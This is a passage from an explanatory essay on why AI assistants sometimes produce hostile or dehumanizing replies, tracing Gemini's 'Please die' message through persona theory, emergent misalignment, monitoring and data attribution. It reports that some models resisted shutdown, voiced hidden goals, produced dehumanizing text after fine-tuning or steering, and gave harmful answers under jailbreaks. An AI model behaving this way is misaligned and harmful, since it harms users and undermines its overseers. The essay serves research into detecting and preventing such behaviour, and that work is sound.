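$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{reply}) \propto P(\text{reply} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

Suppose a model starts out giving a helpful programmer a probability of 99.9% and a saboteur 0.1%. The helpful programmer would put an unrequested security flaw in one program in 1,000, and the saboteur in every second one. Training on flawed programs would then change the probabilities quickly:

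| Training examples | Helpful programmer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| One unrequested flaw | 67% | 33% |
| Two unrequested flaws | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Two flaws that the user asked for | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last row assumes that both characters would supply a flaw on request, so the examples give no evidence about which one the model is playing. The numbers are invented and exaggerate how quickly the change happens. Real models trained on thousands of flawed programs still answer most unrelated questions normally. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

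### What the account predicts about dehumanizing language

If the account is right, an assistant will use dehumanizing language when further training or the conversation itself makes a contemptuous character more likely. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a message from February 2024 in which a user addressed Microsoft's Copilot as "SupremacyAGI", an AI that people were legally required to worship. Copilot typically answered in character, with lines such as "I am your superior and your master."

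A model's reply can also make similar replies more likely, because it becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. Understanding AI suggests that this made Grok's behavior worse in July 2025. The Grok account on X could read a live feed of users' posts about its pro-Hitler remarks, while the version on xAI's website had no such feed and did not change in the same way.

A question about splitting nursing-home fees is little evidence for a contemptuous character, so the account predicts that burden framing will be rare in the answer. But a character who isn't a villain could also use that framing. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. A model playing a physician from 1912 might similarly adopt Fernald's opinions along with his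 courteous tone. Marks and colleagues don't report a test of this.

### Evidence for the account

When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have taught it that goal. This result makes it more plausible that fiction about machines shaped Gemini's message. So does the finding in *Alignment Pretraining* that documents about well-behaved AI improved assistants' choices.

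Measurements inside models provide stronger evidence. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout pretraining. At 17 points in training, they had the model write as a character with a certain trait and as one with the opposite trait. The difference between the average activations is the trait's persona vector:

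$$v_{\text{evil}} = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then added this vector to the model's activations while it answered neutral questions. A vector for "evil", meaning a desire to harm or manipulate people, already worked in a copy of the model saved after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early copies also made the finished assistant's answers more evil, though vectors from later copies were more effective. Preference training weakened the effect more than the other stages of post-training but didn't remove it.

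This is good evidence that pretraining creates the direction and that post-training mainly weakens it. It doesn't show that the assistant would express the trait on its own, because the researchers had to add the vector. Their "evil" character is also malicious rather than specifically dehumanizing.

### Doubts about its completeness

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", a fictional monster that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, a simple "router" might switch between characters to achieve something that post-training rewarded, such as keeping users engaged.

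In one of their experiments, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing, which counts against the idea that a post-trained model only simulates text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip that would decide between a math problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the math problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many variations, its base model gave the two results roughly equal probability.

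A model can also stop playing the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the placeholder "{prompt}", it replied with many lines of Python code, apparently because it was continuing a program. Pretraining text could therefore surface when an odd input makes a conversation look like another kind of document. The last message to Gemini was garbled enough to raise this possibility, but Gemini addressed the user directly, and its reply didn't read like the continuation of a test page.

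Critics doubt that the account will hold up as training changes. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *the persona selection model* suggests that reinforcement learning may come to use more computing power than pretraining. A model's behavior might then depend less on characters from its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues also expect more post-training to create opportunities for goals that don't belong to any character, but they didn't find that their account became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

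*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derives from the account the testable prediction that a base model should already contain all the "ingredients" of the assistant it becomes. For dehumanizing language, researchers could check whether the base model predicts a contemptuous speaker in the same conversations where the assistant turns contemptuous.

### Emergent misalignment

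The best-known evidence that training can bring out a hostile character is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, then asked it about other subjects. When they asked for a wish, the model answered, "my wish is to completely destroy the world", and when they asked about a dinner party, its guests included Hitler, Goebbels and Himmler.

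*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

The result supports the persona account because of its controls. The effect didn't appear after training on secure code, and it largely disappeared when the user said the insecure code was for teaching. The insecure code was nearly the same with or without that explanation, but a helpful teacher might write it on request, while someone who slips it into a customer's program is probably careless or malicious.

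This contrast may not hold for every model. When Nadaf trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the same two datasets, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first step of training pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers with the insecure code, but the answers it wrote didn't reflect this difference.

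These replies are unprompted, but they show what bad training examples can bring out, not how an ordinary assistant behaves. Also, wanting to destroy humanity is hostile but not dehumanizing in itself.

### How OpenAI found the toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first produced emergent misalignment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They then compared the model before and after such training:

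1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it read pretraining text. This is a second, smaller program that breaks each activation into a few features from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary had 2.1 million features, and only 64 could be active for any one token.
2. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 questions and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed:

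$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{before}}$$

3. They ranked the features by this change and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
4. They steered the original model with each of these features at the same strength.
5. They took the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers and adjusted the strength of each so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features with especially strong effects.
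6. They subtracted the same directions from the misaligned models to see whether their answers improved.
7. They read the web pages and chats that activated each of the ten most strongly.

Steering in both directions helps distinguish a cause of misalignment from a side effect of fine-tuning, since a feature could become more active during fine-tuning without affecting the answers. If adding the feature makes a normal model misaligned and subtracting it makes a misaligned model behave better, the feature almost certainly contributes to the behavior.

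The feature with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. It also responded strongly to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character without moral limits, and less strongly to other jailbreaks. Many of the other nine features were related to sarcasm or fiction.

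The team also found a reason why fine-tuning on bad advice makes the feature more active. When they steered the original model toward the toxic persona without fine-tuning it, it became better at predicting the bad advice in all the datasets. Fine-tuning rewards better prediction, so strengthening an existing character may be an easy way for the model to fit the examples.

Some of the steered answers were dehumanizing: the model presented people as livestock and property without being prompted to show contempt. Asked which historical events it would change, it proposed killing and enslaving more Native Americans, then added a section titled "Getting More Females for Breeding". When designing a religion, it told readers to treat women and children as "YOUR possessions". But these are a few selected samples from a model whose activations the researchers had altered, and nobody counted how often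 such language appeared.

### What activates the feature

In web text, the toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable people. Wang and colleagues quote three passages. In one, captured German airmen joke about shelling mansions. Another, apparently satirical, describes Texas patriotically reintroducing slavery during the Second World War. The third is a news story about an Australian award for sexist remarks, which went to students who had distributed beer holders with a joke about rape.

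At least two of these passages quote offensive remarks without endorsing them, and the award is meant to shame its recipients. Text that exposes contempt can therefore activate the same feature as text that expresses it. This suggests that removing only pages that advocate hatred would leave plenty of material for learning a hostile character, though it doesn't prove that the model learned the feature from pages that expose contempt. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traces similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination.

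One of the feature's top chat examples is closer to the Gemini case. It contains the end of a sentence describing some group of people as "a blight on society" who "do not deserve to live", then an instruction to make the text even more offensive, and then a list of humiliating scenes. In one scene, a shop refuses to give free cake to a homeless man.

The example is suggestive because it connects a feature for hostile characters with language much like Gemini's "a burden on society" and "a blight on the landscape", but it doesn't explain Gemini's message. The user in the example had asked for offensive text, so the language was prompted. The feature's strongest activations often fall on words other than the most hostile ones, so the word "blight" may not have mattered. The feature also belongs to GPT-4o, and Google doesn't appear to have published anything comparable about Gemini's activations.

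The search also targeted malice. An automatic grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The grader might well have passed answers that politely described people as burdens, so the search could have missed a feature for such language. Researchers could repeat the search with a grader that recognizes it.

### Hostile replies from other kinds of training

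Two results in the appendices to *Persona Features* show that hostile replies can have other causes. The first is about a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI uses for internal evaluations. Its developers removed refusals from its post-training examples and rewarded it for answering every request, including those for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm.

Before any fine-tuning on bad advice, 7% of this model's answers to the 44 questions were misaligned. In about half of those, the user asked how to handle an everyday problem, and the model recommended suicide and gave detailed instructions. Most of the rest were lists of insults that nobody had requested or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

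This may be the published test result closest to Gemini's "Please die." But the helpful-only model is not a base model, and Wang and colleagues attribute its behavior to the helpful-only training. The model presumably learned about self-harm methods in pretraining, but rewarding it in post-training for giving instructions to people who want them seems to have taught it to give them to people who don't. Recommending suicide also isn't necessarily dehumanizing, although it would be if the model argued that the user's life had no worth.

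The behavior was limited to a few areas, and further training could strengthen it without any malicious examples. When the team fine-tuned the helpful-only model on ordinary human-written material, the share of misaligned answers rose to as much as three times the original level. The misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before.

For the second result, the team fine-tuned the normal, safety-trained GPT-4o on answers and code that people had written, such as solutions to math problems. After only 5 to 10 training steps, some versions gave both hostile and incoherent answers. In one of the milder examples, a model trained on harmless Python code was asked how to keep a neighbor off the lawn. It suggested a polite request, then a sign, and finally urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance".

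Hostility and incoherence rose together. Among versions that remained mostly coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Datasets with errors or security flaws were only slightly worse than harmless ones, and neither kind strongly activated the toxic persona feature. Having GPT-4o lightly reword the human answers before training reduced the problem.

These findings suggest that training can also lead to hostile replies by disrupting the model, rather than by strengthening a villainous character. Wang and colleagues think the disruption may have occurred because the human answers differed too much from what GPT-4o would have written. A disrupted model produces strange text, some of it hostile. This explanation fits Gemini's message poorly because that reply was fluent and consistent throughout. It might better fit a case like Yuanbao's New Year card, where one obscenity replaced a greeting,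 but there is no direct evidence for that either.

### Whether there is a single hostile character

Nadaf tested the persona account by trying to block the character during training. He ran a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a Chinese open model, on identical answers after introductions that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The differences overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects, including code and sports.

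He then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the harmful training relied on something already in the model. But the evidence comes from one model that had already been through post-training, so it can't show that pretraining put the directions there. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behavior in the training examples, so the method may have blocked more than a character.

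Other studies question whether misaligned models are playing a consistent villain. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with models told to be evil. The fine-tuned models became less evil as questions got further from their training examples, while the others showed no consistent pattern. If fine-tuning had switched on a general evil character, distance from the training examples shouldn't have mattered so much.

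In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad examples. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, which is consistent with playing a villain, while others identified as aligned AI systems despite behaving harmfully.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked versions of four models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and to answer questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered every question ten times.

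After the models were trained on insecure code, the characters they played became cruder. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. The characters also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions, and a measure of this variety fell by 10.5% in the last layer.

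Part of this damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48%. Across the four models, it reduced consistency by 60%, compared with 75% for insecure code. The loss of variety inside Qwen3 was small in most layers. Costa and Vicente trained only one version for each condition.

Costa and Vicente's most direct challenge to the persona account comes from the answers models gave when they weren't playing a role. A normal model told to play a toxic character gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most models trained on insecure code still rated both highly, so they hadn't simply adopted a toxic character's values. Costa and Vicente suggest that the toxic persona feature could reflect either a hostile character or a failure to maintain coherent characters, and they accept that both could happen at once.

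In the steering experiments, strengthening one feature was enough to produce a recognizable villain in GPT-4o, so the hostile character is hard to dismiss entirely. But the evidence against a single, consistent character weakens one version of the worry about old rhetoric, that a complete eugenicist character learned from the training text lies behind the Assistant. Harmful training may instead produce a mixture of hostile habits, with only some of the vocabulary such a character would use.

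### Monitoring drift

If a model can move away from the Assistant character, developers could measure the movement and intervene. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the ordinary Assistant, which gave them a direction for measuring how Assistant-like a model is at any moment.

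The direction seems to come partly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added it to two base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the models were more likely to describe supportive professions such as therapist or consultant.

The team then simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges. Help with coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away. The user's latest message predicted the model's position much better than the change in position since the previous reply. In a separate test, the farther a model was from the Assistant in one reply, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

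A character's distance from the Assistant doesn't by itself make it hostile. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Llama 3.3 was sympathetic when it encouraged a simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind. The user had raised the subject, so that reply would not count as unprompted.

Lu and colleagues also tested activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far:

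$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0)$$

Here *h* is the model's activation, *v* is the Assistant axis (a vector of length 1), and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model's position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of *v* to raise the position to 5. If the position is 8, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. It hasn't been tested on replies as rare as Gemini's. Gemini's reply also came in a homework session, which resembles the practical tasks that kept these models stable.

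Much longer sessions may be less stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) examines coding sessions, one 1,242 turns long, and finds drift was common across 23 models but varied widely among them. However, it measures whether a model still sounds like an assistant, not whether it becomes hostile.

Other monitors track changes during training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad. Misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good health advice didn't fully repair it. Its misaligned answers fell to 0.5%, but the feature's activity stayed above its original level.

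Internal monitors don't always detect a change earlier than tests of the model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor by Nghiem and colleagues that separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, even with kinds of data it hadn't seen before, but detected the change at about the same point in training as those tests did. All internal monitors also require access to a model's activations or parameters.

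These monitors could miss burden framing even if they caught all open hostility. The roles closest to the Assistant include evaluator, analyst and consultant, and people in those roles are the most likely to describe an elderly father's care as a poor use of the family's money. A reply that did so calmly might look normal on the Assistant axis. To catch it, developers would need a direction for contempt itself, built from examples that include polite contempt.

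## Tracing outputs back to training documents

Finding a hostile direction inside a model doesn't show which documents the model learned it from. Data attribution methods try to do that by estimating which training examples made a particular output more likely. But a "source" can also mean a document that contains the same words as the output, or one that resembles it. These can be different documents, and each kind of search uses a different method:

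| Question | Method | What it might find for "You are a burden on society" |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents contain the same words? | Exact text search | A museum page that quotes the phrase to condemn it |
| Which documents resemble the output? | Embedding retrieval | A forum post telling a stranger that he costs everyone else money |
| Which documents made it more likely? | Influence functions | Either of these, or a scene in a novel that shares none of the words |

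### Finding the same words or a similar meaning

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches everything the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on, including its post-training data, for a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. Passages that start with the same words are next to each other, so the program can find a phrase in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search.

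Given a reply, the tool does the following:

1. It finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing from one sentence into the next.
2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens in the reply.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages for each stretch and ranks them by the words they share with the whole conversation.

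The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to process an average reply. For a message as short as Gemini's, it would keep only about four stretches of text, so a researcher interested in one sentence would do better to search for it directly.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the output. Exact search also misses small changes in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on very short code snippets but fell far behind another method on longer ones with renamed variables. Similarly, a search for "a burden on society" would miss "a burden on the community".

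Exact matches may also reveal little about a model's judgments. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies the tool to moral decisions by OLMo-2-32B. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself.

Embedding retrieval can find paraphrases, because a text-embedding model assigns similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in way to retrieve training data similar to any piece of its output. But similarity doesn't establish cause, since a model might have written the same sentence without seeing the similar document.

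### Deriving the influence formula

An influence function estimates how a reply's probability would change if one training document were given slightly more weight in training. The calculation uses gradients. A gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, how quickly some quantity changes as that parameter increases.

Let *L*(*z*) be the model's loss on document *z*, which measures how badly the model predicts *z*. Let *J* be the total loss over the corpus.

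1. Suppose that training stops at the parameters where *J* is lowest. The gradient of *J* is zero there.
2. Give document *z* an extra weight ε, so that training minimizes *J* + ε*L*(*z*) instead. If ε is 1, this is the same as adding another copy of the document.
3. The lowest point moves by a small amount Δ. Near the old lowest point, the gradient of *J* is approximately *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian, a table showing how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. At the new lowest point the two gradients must cancel, so *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*) = 0.
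4. Solving for the movement gives Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
5. Multiplying this by the gradient of the reply's log-probability gives the change in that log-probability. Dividing by ε gives the influence of *z*:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt})^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

The first gradient shows which changes to the parameters would make the reply more likely. The last gradient shows which changes would make the document harder to predict. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the formula has a minus sign. The inverse Hessian reduces the effect of any change that would make the model much worse at predicting the rest of the corpus.

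In this invented example, the model has only two parameters, and the Hessian has no entries that link them:

| Parameter | Reply's gradient | Curvature | Document's gradient | Contribution to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 40 | −1 | 2 / 40 = 0.05 |
| Second | 1 | 10 | −1 | 1 / 10 = 0.10 |

The first parameter has twice as much effect on the reply but contributes half as much influence, because the rest of the corpus resists changes to it four times as strongly. The total influence is 0.15, so another copy of the document would multiply the reply's probability by *e*^0.15, or about 1.16.

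In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) write the formula for the loss on the output instead of its log-probability. This reverses the sign, so in their version a negative score means the document made the output more likely.

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it. Large language models satisfy neither condition, so researchers replace the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, with an approximation that they can always invert. They also have to simplify it, because the full table for a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries.

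### The reply about being shut down

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to models this large. They used Anthropic research models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and, for most of their experiments, searched at least 10 million passages from the pretraining data.

In their best-known example, a user told an early AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant answered, "I do not consent to being shut down," and said it enjoyed living and learning.

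For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, tells the departing crew that it enjoys working with them. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who meets a snake. A third, from a separate search of passages that shared words with the conversation, described a day of chronic illness as an argument between parts of the body. All three were about wanting or struggling to go on living, and none contained the reply.

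The smallest model's results were much less meaningful. Its top passages included one about Anglican churches "existing under their own authority" and one about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". Both passages shared words with the reply but had nothing to do with its subject.

This fits the science-fiction explanation of Gemini's message. It also suggests that the documents that led to "Please die" might not be hateful or contain those words. But the user in the shutdown example had brought up shutting down an AI, while the student using Gemini had asked about grandparents.

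Grosse and colleagues analyzed pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant, so their results show which passages helped make such a reply possible. They don't show why it was still possible after post-training or why the assistant produced the reply.

They also found that a passage had much more influence when its phrases came in the same order as in the conversation. If that applies here, text that moves from the cost of old-age care to contempt for old people would influence a reply like Gemini's more than text that starts with the contempt. However, the effect of order may reflect a limitation of influence functions rather than of how models learn.

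### Studies that reach pretraining data

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the whole pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, the 160 billion tokens of C4, instead of a sample. To test a document their method had found, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured how much more likely the output became.

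The tracing method TrackStar was best at finding documents that raised the probability of a factual answer, but an ordinary word-based search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Some of the most influential documents only reinforced general patterns, such as which names or places are common. A page containing "a burden on society" may therefore have had less effect on a model's use of the phrase than many pages without it.

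The closest study to the topic of dehumanizing language is about toxicity. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They first tried to trace the model's own toxic replies, but these were too rare and too similar to be useful, so they used toxic examples from *RealToxicityPrompts* instead. They then removed the most influential documents and retrained the model from scratch.

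This standard approach worked poorly. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity by 21%, meaning the model became worse at predicting text.

Coalson and colleagues did better by scoring individual tokens. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless replies, which removed common words that had scored highly for irrelevant reasons. They then trained new models to avoid predicting the 2% of tokens most responsible for toxicity, which made the models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that the selected tokens contributed to toxicity, but the models were small and had no assistant training, and the researchers targeted toxic text rather than polite contempt.

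### Studies that trace fine-tuning data

Most recent work traces harmful replies to fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, hid a small set of harmful examples among many ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. Their method, representation gradient tracing, describes each example by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the change to its internal states that would make the start of the response more likely. It looks for the training examples whose descriptions are most similar to the harmful reply's.

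They measured how many of each method's 100 highest-ranked examples were ones they had planted. LESS, which compares gradients for a small set of added parameters, did best among the older methods:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard influence function | 5.6% | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 55.6% | 45.3% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100% |

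The planted examples were very different from the ordinary ones, so they were much easier to find than a few influential pages in web text. Recognizing harmful examples also doesn't show which of them had the most effect.

In *Concept Influence* (February 2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues traced traits instead of particular strings of words. They replaced the gradient of the model's reply in the influence formula with the gradient of a concept's activation, such as the direction for "evil". For a reply that encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned privacy and speech laws, ordinary influence functions pointed to concepts such as legal terms and tax relief, while the new method pointed to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. They tested their rankings of training data by retraining.

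The team fine-tuned models on four datasets that were half harmless and half bad, then retrained them after removing the examples with the highest or lowest scores. Removing examples by their Concept Influence scores changed the models' behavior more predictably than using ordinary influence functions, but the scoring was just as slow, at about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. Measuring how strongly each example activated the "evil" direction took 57 seconds. This shortcut sometimes failed when the training examples were about a very different subject, such as math.

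The shortcut worked well on a real collection of human-written conversations. A model fine-tuned on the whole collection had an "evil" score of about 2.3 out of 100. A model fine-tuned on only the 5% that the shortcut ranked safest scored 0.8 and was no worse at following instructions.

In September, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied attribution to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing them:

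| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

In a mixture of good and bad advice, a safety classifier recognized the bad examples better than influence scores did, but it was no better at choosing which ones to remove. Some bad examples therefore mattered more than others, and the scores helped identify the most important ones. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, though this explained only part of their effect.

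Influence functions are too slow for very large datasets. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, published in June, trained a small text-embedding model to imitate their rankings. They tested it on two pools of 10,000 chat examples, each containing 66 toxic ones. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score about 0.007:

| Method | Score on first pool | Score on second pool | Time for first pool |
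|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.29 | 0.30 | Not reported |
| Same embedding model, untrained | 0.54 | 0.55 | 126 seconds |
| Influcoder | 0.65 | 0.71 | 126 seconds, plus 247 to set up |
| LESS | 0.66 | 0.76 | 4,801 seconds |

Influcoder was almost as accurate as LESS and much faster, but its performance dropped sharply on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Kachler and colleagues also relied on earlier work for evidence that removing the examples makes a model less toxic.

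These four studies provide little evidence about whether old rhetoric survives from pretraining, because they searched only fine-tuning data or similar sets of examples. None looked for dehumanizing language.

### Unstable scores and disagreement between methods

Influence estimates can be unreliable even when the method seems sound. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. One reason was error in approximating the inverse Hessian. A more basic one was that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behavior.

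A method can also work on a small set of documents and fail on a large one. Chang and colleagues tested how well an older method, TRAK, could find sentences that stated a given fact, using a scale on which 1 would mean that it always ranked a correct sentence first. TRAK scored 0.401 when there were about 300 distractors, but only 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. Success with 10,000 chat examples is therefore weak evidence that a method could find the right pages among billions.

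Attribution methods often trace the same output to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. Methods based on the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, agreed moderately on how to rank training examples, while methods based on different kinds agreed little. This pattern was similar across models. If one method traced a reply to a eugenics lecture and another traced it to a screenplay, their scores alone couldn't show which was right.

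A reply may also have no single source. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. That is a large share, but 1% is still a great many passages. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and removing a document with a score of 0.1 would lower a reply's probability by only about 10%, but removing 2,000 documents with an average score of 0.001 would divide it by *e*², or about 7, if their effects simply added up.

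Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the effect of a group of documents is often not the sum of their individual effects. Researchers therefore have to test groups of documents by changing the training data. Even if removing essays about the cost of disabled people changes the model's output as predicted, the test might not prove why, because it also removes text about disability.

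### Tracing one sentence in an open model

A researcher could use influence functions to investigate where a model like OLMo-2-32B could have learned to write "You are a burden on society". The prompt could be the student's conversation with Gemini, and the reply could be this sentence. The model wouldn't have to produce the sentence on its own, because influence functions estimate how training documents affect the probability the model gives it.

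1. **Measure the probability.** The researcher would measure it in the base model and after each stage of post-training. Measuring it again with the questions changed to soil chemistry would show whether the subject of the conversation mattered.
2. **Search for the words.** An exact search for "a burden on society" would find the pages that endorse, quote or reject the phrase. The researcher should also check the post-training data, where even a few matches could matter.
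3. **Search for the meaning.** Embedding retrieval would add passages such as "people like him take and never give back".
4. **Estimate influence.** Many pages would make any sentence about burdens more likely, including a kind one. The researcher could cancel much of that effect by tracing the difference between two replies:

$$f = \log P(\text{“You are a burden on society”}) - \log P(\text{“You are not a burden on society”})$$

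5. **Group the results.** The highest-scoring documents might include eugenics lectures, leaflets on elder abuse, forum insults and stories about hostile machines. If different methods favored different groups, the researcher would keep all of them as candidates.
6. **Retrain.** The researcher would train several models without each group and several without the same number of similar but harmless documents. If the sentence became less likely only when the eugenics lectures were missing, that would be good evidence that they contributed to it.

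Retraining a 32-billion-parameter model several times would be extremely expensive, so the researcher would probably use a smaller one, and the result might not hold for the original. Paulo and colleagues found that rankings of the most influential examples of bad advice often differed between models. For career and educational advice, the rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while those from repeated runs of the same model matched closely.

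### Why outsiders can't trace Gemini's reply

For the same reason, tracing the sentence in an open model wouldn't show where Gemini got it. Outsiders can't trace it in Gemini itself because exact search and embedding retrieval require Gemini's training documents, and influence functions also require its parameters. Searching the public web could show that "a burden on society" is a common phrase, but not which pages Gemini trained on or how much those pages affected its output.

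Gemini has a "double-check response" feature that highlights parts of a reply and shows similar results from Google Search. Liu and colleagues note that those results change over time and differ from Gemini's training data. A page that matches this reply might have gone online after Gemini wrote it, especially since many news sites have quoted it.

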